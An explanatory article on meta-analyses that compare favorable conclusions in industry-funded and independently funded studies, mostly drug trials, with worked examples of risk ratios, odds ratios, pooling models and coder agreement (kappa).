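# Meta-analyses that pool studies by sponsor to measure the odds of favorable conclusions

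## What a sponsorship meta-analysis measures

A sponsorship meta-analysis measures whether a study is more likely to favor a product when the product's maker paid for the study than when someone else did. The sponsor is whoever paid, whether a company, a government body or a charity. A meta-analysis combines the numerical results of two or more separate studies, and this kind combines papers that sort studies by sponsor. The method developed in medicine, where the manufacturers of drugs and devices fund many of the trials that guide doctors' choice of treatment.

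### Three levels of data

Researchers gather a set of primary studies, each a single piece of original research such as one trial of a cholesterol drug. They record who paid for each study and whether its outcome was favorable, then compare the company-funded studies with the rest. The paper they publish is a sponsorship comparison. For *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* (2007), Bero, Oostvogel and colleagues coded 192 randomized trials that tested a statin, a common type of cholesterol-lowering drug, against another statin or a different drug.

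A review collects many sponsorship comparisons and pools their figures. *Scope and impact of financial conflicts of interest in biomedical research* (Bekelman, Li and Gross, 2003) pooled eight comparisons covering 1,140 primary studies. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) included 75 papers.

A meta-analysis that pools eight surveys covers far more than eight trials, because each survey itself covers many. Reviewers who work from published comparisons also inherit the definitions the earlier teams chose, and these may differ. One team may count a study as company-funded when the company only supplied the drug, while another looks for a grant.

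### Results and conclusions

"Favorable" can describe a study's result or its conclusion. A favorable result is a numerical finding in the sponsor's interest, usually a statistically significant benefit of its product. A favorable conclusion is a verdict by the authors in the sponsor's interest, regardless of the numerical findings. Bero and colleagues coded the two separately. They counted a result on a trial's main outcome as favorable if it was statistically significant and pointed toward the drug under test, and a conclusion as favorable if the authors preferred that drug to its rival. For trials that aim only to show that a drug is no worse than its rival, equivalence counted as both a favorable result and a favorable conclusion. If a trial finds no significant difference between two drugs but its authors still recommend the drug under test, it has an inconclusive result and a favorable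 conclusion.

Favorable results and favorable conclusions can even differ by sponsor in opposite directions. Krauth, Anglemyer and colleagues (2014), in *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*, looked at animal experiments on statins and hardening of the arteries. Results favored the statin in 9 of the 17 studies with some industry money (53%) and in 18 of the 25 with only other funding (72%). Conclusions favored it in 18 of 19 studies with industry money (95%) and in 21 of 28 without (75%). The numbers are small enough that chance alone could produce either gap, so the study is more useful as an example of why definitions matter than as evidence about animal research.

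The discrepancy was larger among meta-analyses of blood-pressure drugs. According to a *BMJ* editorial, *Influence of pharmaceutical funding on the conclusions of meta-analyses*, Yank and colleagues found that 55% of those with funding from a single drug company had favorable results, while 92% had favorable conclusions. A reviewer who recorded only the results would therefore describe these papers very differently from one who recorded only the conclusions.

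### From counts to ratios

Suppose a team codes 200 studies, half of them company-sponsored, and gets these invented but realistic counts:

| | Favorable | Not favorable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsored studies | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Other studies | 60 | 40 | 100 |

There are three common ways to express the gap.

| Measure | Calculation | Value | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio | (80/100) ÷ (60/100) | 1.33 | 1.11 to 1.61 |
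| Odds ratio | (80/20) ÷ (60/40) | 2.67 | 1.42 to 5.02 |
| Difference | 80% − 60% | 20 percentage points | 8 to 32 points |

The risk ratio compares the share of favorable studies in each group. Here, sponsored studies are 1.33 times as likely to be favorable. ("Risk" is a term from research on disease and means probability here.) The odds ratio compares odds, the number of favorable studies for each unfavorable one. The odds are 4 to 1 in the sponsored group and 1.5 to 1 in the other. For both ratios, a value of 1 means no difference between the groups.

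Ratios are lopsided around 1, because a halving (0.5) and a doubling (2) are opposites but their average is 1.25. Analysts therefore calculate a ratio's interval from its natural logarithm and convert back at the end, as Higgins, Li and Deeks explain in *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect* (2024), a chapter of the standard handbook for medical reviewers. The logarithm of 1.33 is 0.288. Its standard error, a measure of how far chance would typically move the estimate, is √(1/80 − 1/100 + 1/60 − 1/100), or 0.096. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a range from 0.100 to 0.475, which converts back to 1.11 to 1.61. For the odds ratio, the standard error is √(1/80 + 1/20 + 1/60 + 1/40), or 0.323, and the same steps give 1.42 to 5.02. The difference needs no logarithm, and its standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/100 + 0.6 × 0.4/100), about 6.3 points.

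If the team repeatedly drew a fresh set of 200 studies from the same field and computed such an interval each time, about 95 in every 100 intervals would contain the true ratio. This does not mean that the true ratio has a 95% chance of lying between 1.11 and 1.61, a misreading that the textbook appendix *Fundamental Statistics* describes as common. The whole interval lies above 1, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The interval accounts only for chance, and would not widen to reflect coding errors such as misread funding statements.

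Readers can confuse the odds ratio with the risk ratio. If the odds ratio is 2.67 and the risk ratio is 1.33, sponsored studies are 1.33 times as likely to be favorable, not 2.67 times. The two ratios are close when the outcome is rare, but favorable studies are usually common. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports favorable results in 279 of 303 trials funded only by industry and 85 of 106 trials with mixed funding. These counts give an odds ratio of 2.9 but a risk ratio of only 1.15.

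When 60% of the comparison group is favorable, the risk ratio cannot exceed 1.67, because no group can be more than 100% favorable. The risk ratio also depends on whether one counts favorable or unfavorable studies. Counting unfavorable studies in the example (20 against 40) gives a risk ratio of 0.5, so the same table supports both "a third more likely to be favorable" and "half as likely to be unfavorable". Switching outcomes only inverts the odds ratio, from 2.67 to 0.375. Higgins and colleagues accept both measures as valid, but they can mislead a reader who mistakes one for the other.

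### Pooling several comparisons

A single comparison is often too small to show whether conclusions differ by funding source. Among trials of infant formula with added probiotics or similar ingredients, *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* reports positive conclusions in 32 of 40 industry-funded trials (80%) and 7 of 11 trials with other funding (64%). These percentages are close to those in the invented table, but the risk ratio of 1.26 has a confidence interval from about 0.78 to 2.02, so the data are consistent with either a large funding gap or none.

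Pooling is meant to help with this. Suppose the invented comparison is pooled with a second, smaller one that has 25 sponsored studies and 25 others, with 15 favorable in each group, so its risk ratio is exactly 1. Most methods use a weighted average rather than counting the two comparisons equally, as Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026) explain in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*. In the simplest version, each comparison's weight is 1 divided by the square of its standard error, so more precise estimates count for more. Here the large comparison gets 85% of the weight and the small one 15%. The pooled risk ratio is 1.28, with an interval from 1.07 to 1.52.

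That calculation uses a fixed-effect model, which assumes that both comparisons estimate one true ratio and differ only by chance. A random-effects model lets the true ratio vary from one field to another and estimates the average. The analyst first estimates how much the ratios vary beyond chance, then adds that amount to the uncertainty of each comparison. This makes the weights more equal (77% and 23% here) and widens the interval. For the same two tables, a standard version of the method gives a ratio of 1.25, with an interval from 0.98 to 1.58. This interval includes 1, whereas the fixed-effect interval did not. Two comparisons are far too few to estimate the variation well, so this example only illustrates the method.

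Deeks and colleagues make no general recommendation between fixed-effect and random-effects models, though they report that many analysts prefer random effects because identical true effects are implausible. That reasoning seems strong for sponsorship, since there is little reason to expect company funding to make the same difference in statin trials as in infant formula trials. But a random-effects model also gives small studies more weight. If the published small studies are skewed because those with unremarkable results went unpublished, the pooled figure will be skewed too.

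Statisticians often report heterogeneity, the variation between estimates that chance does not explain, as I², its percentage of the total variation. I² is about 24% in the two-table example. Deeks and colleagues treat values above 75% as considerable but warn that such cut-offs are rough. When I² is high, a meta-analysis with many comparisons can still have a very narrow interval around the average, even though some fields show a large funding gap and others show none. Deeks and colleagues therefore encourage reviewers who have enough studies to add a prediction interval, which estimates the range in which the true ratio for a new, similar field would fall.

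The older medical reviews used the Mantel-Haenszel method, a fixed-effect technique that works well with sparse data. For each table, the analyst multiplies the number of favorable sponsored studies by the number of unfavorable other studies and divides by the table's total. In the first table, this gives 80 × 40 ÷ 200, or 16. The same calculation with unfavorable sponsored studies and favorable other studies gives 20 × 60 ÷ 200, or 6. The second table gives 3 and 3. The totals across the two tables are 19 and 9, and dividing 19 by 9 gives a pooled odds ratio of 2.11. Some reviews report a "random-effects Mantel-Haenszel" analysis. According to the documentation of metafor, a statistical software package, this is an ordinary random-effects model that uses part of the Mantel-Haenszel method to estimate the heterogeneity.

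All these methods compare sponsored studies with other studies within each field, then combine the results. If analysts instead pooled all the studies together, and companies worked mostly in fields where nearly all treatments succeed, sponsored studies would have favorable conclusions more often even if funding made no difference within any field.

### Association and bias

A pooled ratio above 1 means that sponsorship is associated with more frequent favorable conclusions. Bias is one possible explanation. Cochrane, the organization behind the handbook and many of the best-known medical reviews, defines bias as systematic error, which would leave the average answer wrong however many times one repeated the study. A sponsor could introduce bias through the analysis or the write-up. But companies may also choose to test products that already look promising, in which case more of their studies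 should be favorable.

Unpublished studies can produce the same ratio even if no published study is flawed. Suppose that in the running example companies had completed 133 studies and 80 of them, or 60%, were favorable, the same share as for everyone else. If the companies left 33 of the unfavorable studies unpublished, the published record would show 80 favorable studies out of 100.

Sterne (2013), in *Why the Cochrane risk of bias tool should not include funding source*, argued that the problems with industry research lie mainly in unreported outcomes, unpublished studies and the choice of comparator, and that there was little evidence of worse methods in company trials. One of his examples is VIGOR, a trial Merck funded to compare its painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) with an older drug, naproxen. Patients on rofecoxib had fewer ulcers but about five times the risk of a heart attack, which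 the authors attributed to a protective effect of naproxen. Merck withdrew rofecoxib in 2004, after another trial confirmed the danger. Sterne thought the company's interests had probably influenced the choice of naproxen as the comparator. Comparators are chosen before any patient enrolls, so a check of the trial's conduct would miss this influence.

Lundh and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion from the association. They wrote that sponsorship by the manufacturer "leads to" more favorable results and conclusions, and they inferred an industry bias that standard quality checks do not explain. They may well be right, but the ratio cannot establish this, because nobody assigns sponsors to studies at random and the two groups of studies can differ in many ways besides who paid for them.

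### Three requirements, and a possible use in AI safety

A pooled ratio is informative only if there are enough studies, with a fair number in each funding group. Coding must also be reliable, so that two people who read the same paper agree on who paid and whether the conclusion favors the payer (researchers measure this agreement with a statistic called kappa). Finally, the studies must be similar enough in question and method that funding is a plausible reason for a difference between them. Deeks and colleagues require similarity in any meta-analysis, but they allow a broad mix of studies when the question is broad. For example, trials of several drugs from one class can reasonably yield an average for the class.

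AI safety research is a natural place to try the method. Companies that build AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, also fund and publish research on the risks of these models, including their own. Drug makers similarly fund trials of their own drugs, so a reader might reasonably want the same kind of estimate for AI safety research. But its findings can be harder to classify as favorable or unfavorable to the sponsor. A drug trial usually has a named product and a comparator, so a coder knows what a favorable outcome would be. With a paper on detecting deception in language models, it can be hard to tell which finding the sponsor would have preferred.

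## Sorting one field's studies by funder

The result of a single sponsorship comparison depends on how the team chooses its studies, codes them, and adjusts for other differences between the funding groups, such as trial size. Als-Nielsen, Chen and colleagues (2003) made such a comparison in *Association of funding and conclusions in randomized drug trials*, using 370 trials.

### Choosing the studies

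Als-Nielsen's team took its trials from a random sample of 167 medical reviews in the Cochrane Library, keeping the 25 reviews that had a suitable meta-analysis. The meta-analysis had to concern a yes-or-no outcome, such as death, and pool at least five trials with full published papers. The trials also had to vary in quality, with at least one reporting adequate allocation concealment, which means that the staff enrolling patients could not foresee who would get which treatment, and at least one reporting an inadequate method of concealment.

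Starting from reviews saves a lot of searching. It also protects against one kind of bias, because the reviewers chose the trials to answer a medical question and had no reason to favor one funder's trials. But it narrows the field, since a drug with only two or three trials, all from its maker, could not enter the sample.

Yank, Rennie and Bero (2007), in *Financial ties and concordance between results and conclusions in meta-analyses*, instead tried to find every meta-analysis of blood-pressure drugs in adults published by the end of 2004. They coded whole meta-analyses, whereas Als-Nielsen's team had coded trials. Of 691 candidates, 169 met their criteria. They then dropped 45 that repeated or largely overlapped with another meta-analysis by some of the same authors, which left 124. They kept the earliest version and rolled a die when two had appeared at once. If they had kept the duplicates,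 a company could have raised the count of favorable conclusions by publishing one analysis several times.

*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers the 600 most cited trials, which is a sensible sample for studying influential research. But doctors may cite a trial partly because it favored the new treatment, so these trials are probably more favorable than average, whoever paid for them.

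### Coding the funder

Als-Nielsen and colleagues sorted trials into four groups: nonprofit funding, for-profit funding, both, and no funding reported. Papers often do not report their funding, which makes them hard to sort. Jørgensen, Maric and colleagues (2008), in *Industry-supported meta-analyses compared with meta-analyses with non-profit or no support*, compared 39 meta-analyses of drugs and wrote to ask who had funded the 11 that declared nothing. They received replies about eight, none of which had taken industry money. The numbers are tiny, but a coder who assumed hidden company funding would have been wrong about most of the 11.

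A team must also decide how close a financial link has to be to count. Yank and colleagues counted a meta-analysis as tied to a single drug company if it disclosed such a tie, if a company had sponsored the journal supplement it appeared in, or if its first author had disclosed such a tie in a related paper in the previous three years. Of the 49 meta-analyses with such ties, 12 qualified only through the first author's earlier papers. *Relationship between Conflicts of Interest and Research Results*, a survey of papers from two leading medical journals, reports that 16.6% to 32.6% of them had an author with a conflict of interest, depending on which of three definitions one uses.

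The choice of comparison group matters just as much. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports favorable conclusions in 92% of trials funded solely by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. The comparison excludes trials without industry money because the paper recorded whether each conclusion favored an industry-sponsored treatment, which does not apply when no company is behind the treatment. The gap therefore measures how sole industry funding differs from mixed funding. If companies had the same influence under both arrangements, there would be no gap, however large that influence was.

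### Coding the verdict

Als-Nielsen and colleagues coded each trial's conclusions by whether its authors recommended the experimental drug as the treatment of choice. Jørgensen and colleagues, who reused the code, describe the favorable category as a recommendation without reservations. A trial whose authors thought the drug was promising but wanted more evidence would count as not favorable.

The coding rules for the most-cited trials were much looser. Coders read the conclusion of the abstract and counted a trial as favorable even if it claimed a benefit in only a subgroup of patients. If effectiveness wasn't mentioned, a favorable statement about safety was enough. This probably helps to explain why 92% of the solely industry-funded trials in that sample were favorable, against 51% of the for-profit trials in the 2003 study. When rules are so loose that nearly every study counts as favorable,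 little difference between funders can appear.

The rules for coding results can be loose too. In *Association between industry funding*, Bhandari and colleagues (2004) coded 332 randomized trials, counting a trial as positive if its main outcome was statistically significant. If a trial named no main outcome, they accepted any one significant outcome. If a useless treatment were tested on 20 independent outcomes at the usual 5% threshold, at least one would be significant by chance about 64% of the time.

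Coders also need to know who sells the recommended drug, because recommending the experimental drug helps the funder only if the funder sells it. Jørgensen and colleagues checked this for ten industry-supported meta-analyses. In all four that recommended the experimental drug without reservations, the supporting company sold that drug but not the comparison drug. The same was true of only three of the six that gave no such recommendation. In the other three, the company may have had little reason to want one, so counting them as unfavorable to the sponsor would understate the association between sponsorship and favorable conclusions.

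### Tabulating and adjusting

The percentages below are those that Als-Nielsen and colleagues reported, and the ratios follow from them by arithmetic.

| Funding | Experimental drug recommended as treatment of choice | Risk ratio against nonprofit | Odds ratio against nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit | 16% | 1 | 1 |
| Not reported | 30% | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Nonprofit and for-profit | 35% | 2.2 | 2.8 |
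| For-profit | 51% | 3.2 | 5.5 |

Differences this large are very unlikely to be due to chance (P < .001). Trials with mixed funding fall between the two extremes, as expected if company money, or something associated with it, makes a recommendation more likely.

A table like this cannot separate funding from other differences between the trials. Suppose that 90% of trials with an easy design reach favorable conclusions, and 50% of trials with a hard design, regardless of who pays. If companies run 60 easy trials and 40 hard ones, 74 of their 100 will be favorable. If other funders run 20 easy trials and 80 hard ones, 58 of their 100 will be favorable. The crude risk ratio is 1.28, even though funding makes no difference within either design.

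With one such feature, a team can simply compare funders within each design. With several, the groups soon become too small, so most teams use logistic regression, which estimates the contribution of every feature at once:

ln(odds of a favorable conclusion) = a + b₁ × company funding + b₂ × treatment effect + b₃ × sample size + …

Here company funding is 1 for a company-funded trial and 0 for a nonprofit-funded one. The adjusted odds ratio, e^b₁, is the factor by which company funding multiplies the odds when the other features stay the same. Als-Nielsen and colleagues adjusted for the size of the treatment effect, adverse events, the quality of the methods, the type of control treatment, sample size, and the year and place of publication. The adjusted odds ratio was 5.3 (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 14.4). The crude odds ratio is about 5.5, so the measured differences between the trials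 explain almost none of the gap between the two groups.

If companies got more recommendations only because their drugs worked better, adjusting for the treatment effect should have moved the odds ratio toward 1. It did not, and the paper suggests that company-funded researchers may interpret similar findings more generously. That explanation is plausible, but the model used only one outcome per trial, the one that the Cochrane reviewers had pooled, and trial authors may have based some recommendations on other benefits. The confidence interval is also wide, ranging from a doubling of the odds to a fourteenfold increase.

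Adjustment can also remove too much. *Head-to-head randomized trials are mostly industry sponsored* (Flacco et al., 2015) examined 319 trials from 2011 that compared treatments directly, 182 of them company-funded. The odds ratio for a favorable result was 2.8 (1.6 to 4.7) with company funding and 3.2 (1.5 to 6.6) with a noninferiority or equivalence design, which tests whether a treatment is about as good as its rival, or not much worse. Companies used these designs more often than other funders did, and 55 of the 57 company-funded trials that used them had favorable results. Sample size made no clear difference.

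Whether to adjust for trial design depends on why companies chose it. If they picked noninferiority trials because such trials rarely produce unfavorable results, the design is one way a sponsor gets a favorable result, and adjusting for it hides part of the sponsor's influence. The same holds for the choice of comparator. But if companies mostly develop drugs meant to match existing ones with fewer side effects, the design follows from the medical question and adjustment is right. Teams can seldom tell which is the case, so it is useful to see the odds ratio with and without adjustment.

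Adjusting for study design would sometimes widen the gap between funding groups. Among the industry-funded trials in *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, 98% of nonrandomized trials were favorable, compared with 86% of randomized ones. The mixed-funding group had a smaller share of favorable trials than the group funded solely by industry, even though more of its trials were nonrandomized (28% against 20%).

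### When results and conclusions diverge

Yank and colleagues coded both results and conclusions as for the drug, against it, neutral, unclear or other, and counted only the first category as favorable. Ties to one drug company were not significantly associated with favorable results, but they were associated with favorable conclusions, with an odds ratio of 4.09 (1.30 to 12.83) before adjustment and 5.11 (1.54 to 16.92) after adjustment for the quality of the meta-analysis. Among meta-analyses with such ties, 55% had favorable results and 92% had favorable conclusions. Results and conclusions agreed closely among meta-analyses with nonprofit funding.

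The adjusted odds ratio is close to the 5.3 for drug trials, but the gap in percentages is far smaller. The unadjusted figure implies that 55 of the other 75 meta-analyses, or 73%, had favorable conclusions. Comparing 92% with this rate gives a risk ratio of 1.25, versus 3.2 for the trials.

Some of the mismatch between results and conclusions could be innocent. If a new drug performs as well as an old one, the result counts as neutral, yet the authors might reasonably recommend the new drug for its milder side effects. This would explain the pattern only if company-tied authors faced that situation more often than nonprofit ones. A critical response to the paper, *How valid were the assessments of concordance between results and conclusions?* (2011), points out that one researcher, who knew about the financial ties and expected them to matter, did most of the coding, and that a second coder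 agreed only moderately on conclusions. The *BMJ* editorial *Influence of pharmaceutical funding on the conclusions of meta-analyses* acknowledges the unblinded coding but concludes that the main findings are probably robust.

The estimate may also be too low because some authors in the comparison group had industry ties. That group included 14 meta-analyses with ties to several drug companies and 9 with ties to both companies and nonprofits.

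Krauth and colleagues estimated that animal studies of statins were 1.26 times as likely (0.99 to 1.60) to reach favorable conclusions if they had industry money. But when the team pooled the drugs' effects on hardened arteries, the effects were larger in studies without industry money. Statins reduced disease by an average of 1.99 standard deviations in those studies, compared with 0.73 in industry-funded ones (P < .001).

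One explanation in the paper is that companies benefit from cautious animal results, because an overrated drug leads to expensive human trials that fail. But nearly all the industry-backed studies reached favorable conclusions, which fits poorly with this idea, since a company trying to avoid false hope would presumably want cautious conclusions too. Unpublished studies could also have distorted the results for either group. Industry was the sole sponsor of only 3 of the 63 studies, so the comparison is mostly between studies with mixed funding and studies with no industry funding.

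### A null finding in hand surgery

*Conflicts of Interest and Industry Influence in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Guimarães, Santos and colleagues, 2026) found no significant association between funding and favorable outcomes in 178 hand surgery trials from five journals. It classed a trial as industry-funded if a company supported it or at least one author worked for a healthcare company. Only 32 trials were industry-funded, while 44 had other funding and 102 had none.

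Conclusions favored the tested treatment in 21 of the 32 industry-funded trials (66%), 21 of the 44 with other funding (48%) and 50 of the 102 unfunded ones (49%). The difference across the three groups was not significant (P = 0.217). Combining the two groups without industry money gives a risk ratio of 1.35 (interval from just under 1 to 1.82) and an odds ratio of 2.0 (interval from 0.91 to 4.5). These results are compatible with no difference between funders, but also with the odds ratio of 2.8 from head-to-head trials. With so few industry-funded trials, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that funding does not matter.

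The same caution applies to Jørgensen and colleagues, who found unreserved recommendations in 4 of 10 industry-supported meta-analyses and 4 of 18 with nonprofit or no support. The risk ratio is 1.8, but its interval runs from about 0.6 to 5.7, so unreserved recommendations could be less common with industry support or several times more common.

### When every paper has the same verdict

In 2026 the *American Journal of Public Health* published a study of papers that criticize NOVA, the leading system for classifying foods by how processed they are. Health authorities often use NOVA to decide which foods count as ultraprocessed, and food industry groups object to it. Erica LaFata of the Oregon Research Institute and her co-authors found that 91% of the critical papers had at least one author with financial ties to the food industry, according to The Examination's *Nine in ten research papers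 disputing definition of ultraprocessed foods* (2026).

This figure is the share of critical papers that have industry ties. The risk ratio in a sponsorship comparison instead requires the share of industry-tied papers that are critical and the share of untied papers that are critical. Calculating either share requires also coding papers that do not criticize NOVA.

Suppose there are 100 critical papers, 91 with ties, and 300 other papers about NOVA. The answer then depends entirely on how many of those 300 have ties:

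| Other papers with ties | Critical share of papers with ties | Critical share of papers without ties | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 of 300 (10%) | 91 of 121 (75%) | 9 of 279 (3%) | 23 |
| 150 of 300 (50%) | 91 of 241 (38%) | 9 of 159 (6%) | 6.7 |
| 273 of 300 (91%) | 91 of 364 (25%) | 9 of 36 (25%) | 1.0 |

It seems unlikely that 91% of all authors who write about NOVA have industry ties, so the true ratio is probably above 1. But the published share isn't enough to determine whether it is 2 or 20. A team could estimate the odds ratio by coding only a random sample of the remaining papers, though to estimate the risk ratio it would also need to know what fraction of those papers it had sampled.

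The team would have to search equally hard for ties in both groups. LaFata and her co-authors searched LinkedIn profiles and online biographies and found that, more than two-thirds of the time, authors with ties had not disclosed them in their papers. If coders relied on disclosure statements for the other papers, those papers would look more independent than they were. The team would also have to decide what counts as a paper about NOVA, because including every study that merely uses the system to classify foods would add many uncritical papers and could change the ratio considerably.

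In *Financial Conflicts of Interest and Stance on Tobacco Harm Reduction*, Hendlin, Vora and colleagues (2019) coded 826 articles as for, against or neutral on tobacco harm reduction, the replacement of cigarettes with supposedly safer nicotine products. Of the articles with industry funding, 81% supported harm reduction, compared with 41% of the rest, a risk ratio of about 2. Among articles that took a side, the odds ratio for support was 2.18 with drug-company funding (1.3 to 3.7) and 20.9 with e-cigarette funding (5.3 to 180.7).

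The odds ratio for tobacco-company funding was 59.4, with an interval from 10.1 to infinity because so few tobacco-funded articles opposed harm reduction. About 61% of the 826 articles were letters, editorials and other pieces without new data, so the figures largely describe the positions authors took in a debate. The pattern also held in the empirical studies, where every tobacco-funded article that took a side supported harm reduction.

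## How reliably funders and conclusions can be coded

Coders sometimes misjudge who funded a study or whether its conclusion favors the funder. Random errors usually pull the odds ratio toward 1, which makes funding look less important than it is, but coders who know who funded a study can also push the ratio away from 1.

### Schemes for coding conclusions

The review of infant-formula trials, *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes*, uses a typical coding scheme. A conclusion is positive if the authors preferred the sponsor's product to the control, negative if their interpretation went against it, neutral if they took neither side, and unclear if the paper had no clear conclusion. Two reviewers coded each trial separately and discussed their disagreements, and a third person decided any that remained. They classed 49 of the 67 trials as positive,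 7 as negative, 7 as neutral and 4 as unclear.

To calculate a ratio, a team must reduce these four categories to two. The review's counts allow three ways of doing so:

| Neutral and unclear conclusions | Industry-funded, favorable | Other funding, favorable | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as not favorable | 32 of 40 (80%) | 7 of 11 (64%) | 1.26 | 2.3 |
| Leave out | 32 of 34 (94%) | 7 of 9 (78%) | 1.21 | 4.6 |
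| Count as favorable | 38 of 40 (95%) | 9 of 11 (82%) | 1.16 | 4.2 |

The odds ratio doubles while the risk ratio hardly changes. With so few trials, chance could explain all of these ratios. Still, a reader comparing odds ratios from two reviews could easily mistake a difference in coding rules for a difference between fields.

Whether an inconclusive result should count as favorable depends on what the sponsor wants. A company seeking approval for a new drug gains little from an inconclusive trial, but a company whose drinks may cause weight gain benefits from doubt. Mandrioli, Kearns and Bero (2016) therefore had good reason to count "inconclusive" as favorable in *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship*, which studied reviews of whether artificially sweetened drinks affect weight.

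*Controlled Trials in Children* uses a simpler rule, which counts a conclusion as positive if the authors say they achieved their aim. Coders can apply it without knowing anything about the product. But the rule also counts a trial as positive if it tests a safety concern and confirms it, even though that finding is unfavorable to the manufacturer.

Kjaergard and Als-Nielsen (2002), in *Association between competing interests and authors' conclusions*, rated conclusions on a six-point scale instead of sorting them into categories. A score of one means the trial's authors would make the control treatment standard, and six means they would make the experimental one standard. Trials funded only by companies scored 0.48 points higher on average than trials whose authors declared no competing interests. Most of the 159 trials favored the experimental treatment, so splitting them into favorable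 and unfavorable would have hidden much of the variation. But a half-point difference is hard to interpret, and reviewers cannot readily pool it with risk ratios from other papers.

### Agreement between coders

When two people code the same papers separately, the share on which they agree overstates their reliability, because they would agree on some papers by guessing. Kappa corrects for this. Suppose two coders read the 200 studies in the running example. Each calls 140 of them (70%) favorable, and they agree on 170 (85%). If they had assigned their verdicts at random, both would have said "favorable" for 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, of the studies and "not favorable" for 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. Chance agreement is therefore 58%, and

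kappa = (0.85 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) = 0.64.

The coders achieved 64% (0.64) of the agreement possible beyond chance. *Levels of Evidence in Small Animal Dentistry and Oral Surgery Literature* classifies values from 0.41 to 0.60 as moderate and from 0.61 to 0.80 as good.

Kappa also depends on how common favorable conclusions are. If two coders each called 90% of studies favorable and agreed on 85%, chance agreement would be 82% and kappa only 0.17. So a low kappa in a field where nearly every paper is favorable does not necessarily mean the coders were careless.

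In *Scoping Review of Published Oncology Meta-analyses in High-Impact Oncology Journals* (2023), Haslam, Tuia and Prasad reported a kappa of 0.59 for agreement on conclusions. Two of them coded 93 meta-analyses as positive, negative or equivocal, and the third settled disagreements. Critics noted similarly moderate agreement in Yank and colleagues' study of blood-pressure drugs.

Other teams have coded more reliably, often with narrower questions. *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* gives a kappa of 0.77 for whether a report contained spin (wording that makes a treatment look beneficial although the main result was not significant). For *Antidepressants and Breast and Ovarian Cancer Risk*, coders recorded only whether the researchers had found an association between the drugs and cancer. A second investigator checked the first one's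 coding and disagreed about one of 61 articles.

Training seems to help too. *Effect of standardized training on the reliability of the Cochrane risk of bias assessment tool* compared inexperienced coders' judgments of trial methods with those of experts. Kappa ranged from 0.41 to 0.90 across the items after standardized training, and from 0.10 to 0.81 after minimal training. These items concern methods, so the gain might differ for conclusions.

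Estimating the share of correct codes from a kappa value requires assumptions about the coders' mistakes. If 70% of studies are truly favorable and two coders are each right 90% of the time and make unrelated mistakes, they will agree on 82% of studies and their kappa will be about 0.60. The oncology figure is therefore roughly what we would expect from coders who are each right 90% of the time, although the comparison is loose because that team used three categories. Discussion and a third opinion should also have made the final codes more accurate than either coder's first attempt. But two coders who misread the same papers in the same way will have a high kappa and many wrong codes.

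### What random errors do to the ratio

Take coders who are right 90% of the time for both favorable and unfavorable studies. In the running example, 80% of sponsored studies and 60% of the others are truly favorable. The coders will recognize 90% of the favorable ones and mistake 10% of the rest for favorable:

- Sponsored studies: 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74%
- Other studies: 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 40% = 58%

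The gap shrinks from 20 points to 16, the risk ratio from 1.33 to 1.28 and the odds ratio from 2.67 to 2.06.

Nearly all of the fall in the risk ratio comes from coding unfavorable conclusions as favorable. If coders made only that mistake, with 10% of the unfavorable conclusions, the shares would be 82% and 64%, and the ratio would again be 1.28. If they only missed 10% of the favorable conclusions, the shares would be 72% and 54%, and the ratio would stay at 1.33. A team that cares about the risk ratio should therefore be strict about what it codes as favorable.

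A team that knows its error rates can correct for them. Subtracting 10 points from 74% and dividing by 0.8 recovers the true 80%. To learn those rates, the team needs a sample of papers whose correct codes it is confident about, which is hard to get when coders disagree about tone.

### Coders who know the funder

The calculation above assumes that coders make the same mistakes regardless of who funded the study. But a coder who expects company-funded papers to praise the product may read an ambiguous sentence as praise in a company-funded paper and as caution in a government-funded one.

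Suppose 10 of the 100 papers in each group are ambiguous, and half of those are truly favorable. If coders call every ambiguous company paper favorable and every other ambiguous paper unfavorable, the favorable shares change from 80% and 60% to 85% and 55%, and the risk ratio rises from 1.33 to 1.55. If funding made no difference and 70% of both groups were favorable, the same coding would give shares of 75% and 65%, a ratio of 1.15. Two coders who both expected company papers to be favorable could agree on every paper, so even a perfect kappa would not rule out this bias.

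The remedy is to hide the funder from the people coding the conclusions. *Relationship between Funding Source and Conclusion among Nutrition-Related Scientific Articles* (Lesser, Ebbeling and colleagues, 2007) did this for 206 articles on soft drinks, juice and milk. A coordinator gave two coders only the abstract and discussion of each article, as plain text or as a photocopy with identifying details covered, so they did not see the title, authors, journal or sponsor. If the coders could not agree on a conclusion, they classified it as neutral. The coordinator also dropped any article whose sponsor a coder already knew.

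A different person classified the sponsors from a list, without seeing the articles' methods or findings. This precaution matters because classifying sponsors also takes judgment. Lesser's team counted the US National Dairy Council, a nonprofit, as industry, and put the US Department of Agriculture in an intermediate category because it promotes farm products.

Among the studies that tested a drink or ingredient on people or human tissue, none of those funded entirely by industry had an unfavorable conclusion, compared with 37% of those with no industry funding. The coders did not know who had funded each study, so their expectations are unlikely to explain the difference.

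Kjaergard and Als-Nielsen both coded the trials' conclusions, one knowing the funding and the other not, to test how much hiding the funder matters. Their scores correlated at 0.89 (0.85 to 0.92). This is reassuring, but only 27 of the 159 trials had purely for-profit funding, so the correlation might not have dropped much even if the coder who knew the funding had scored those 27 generously.

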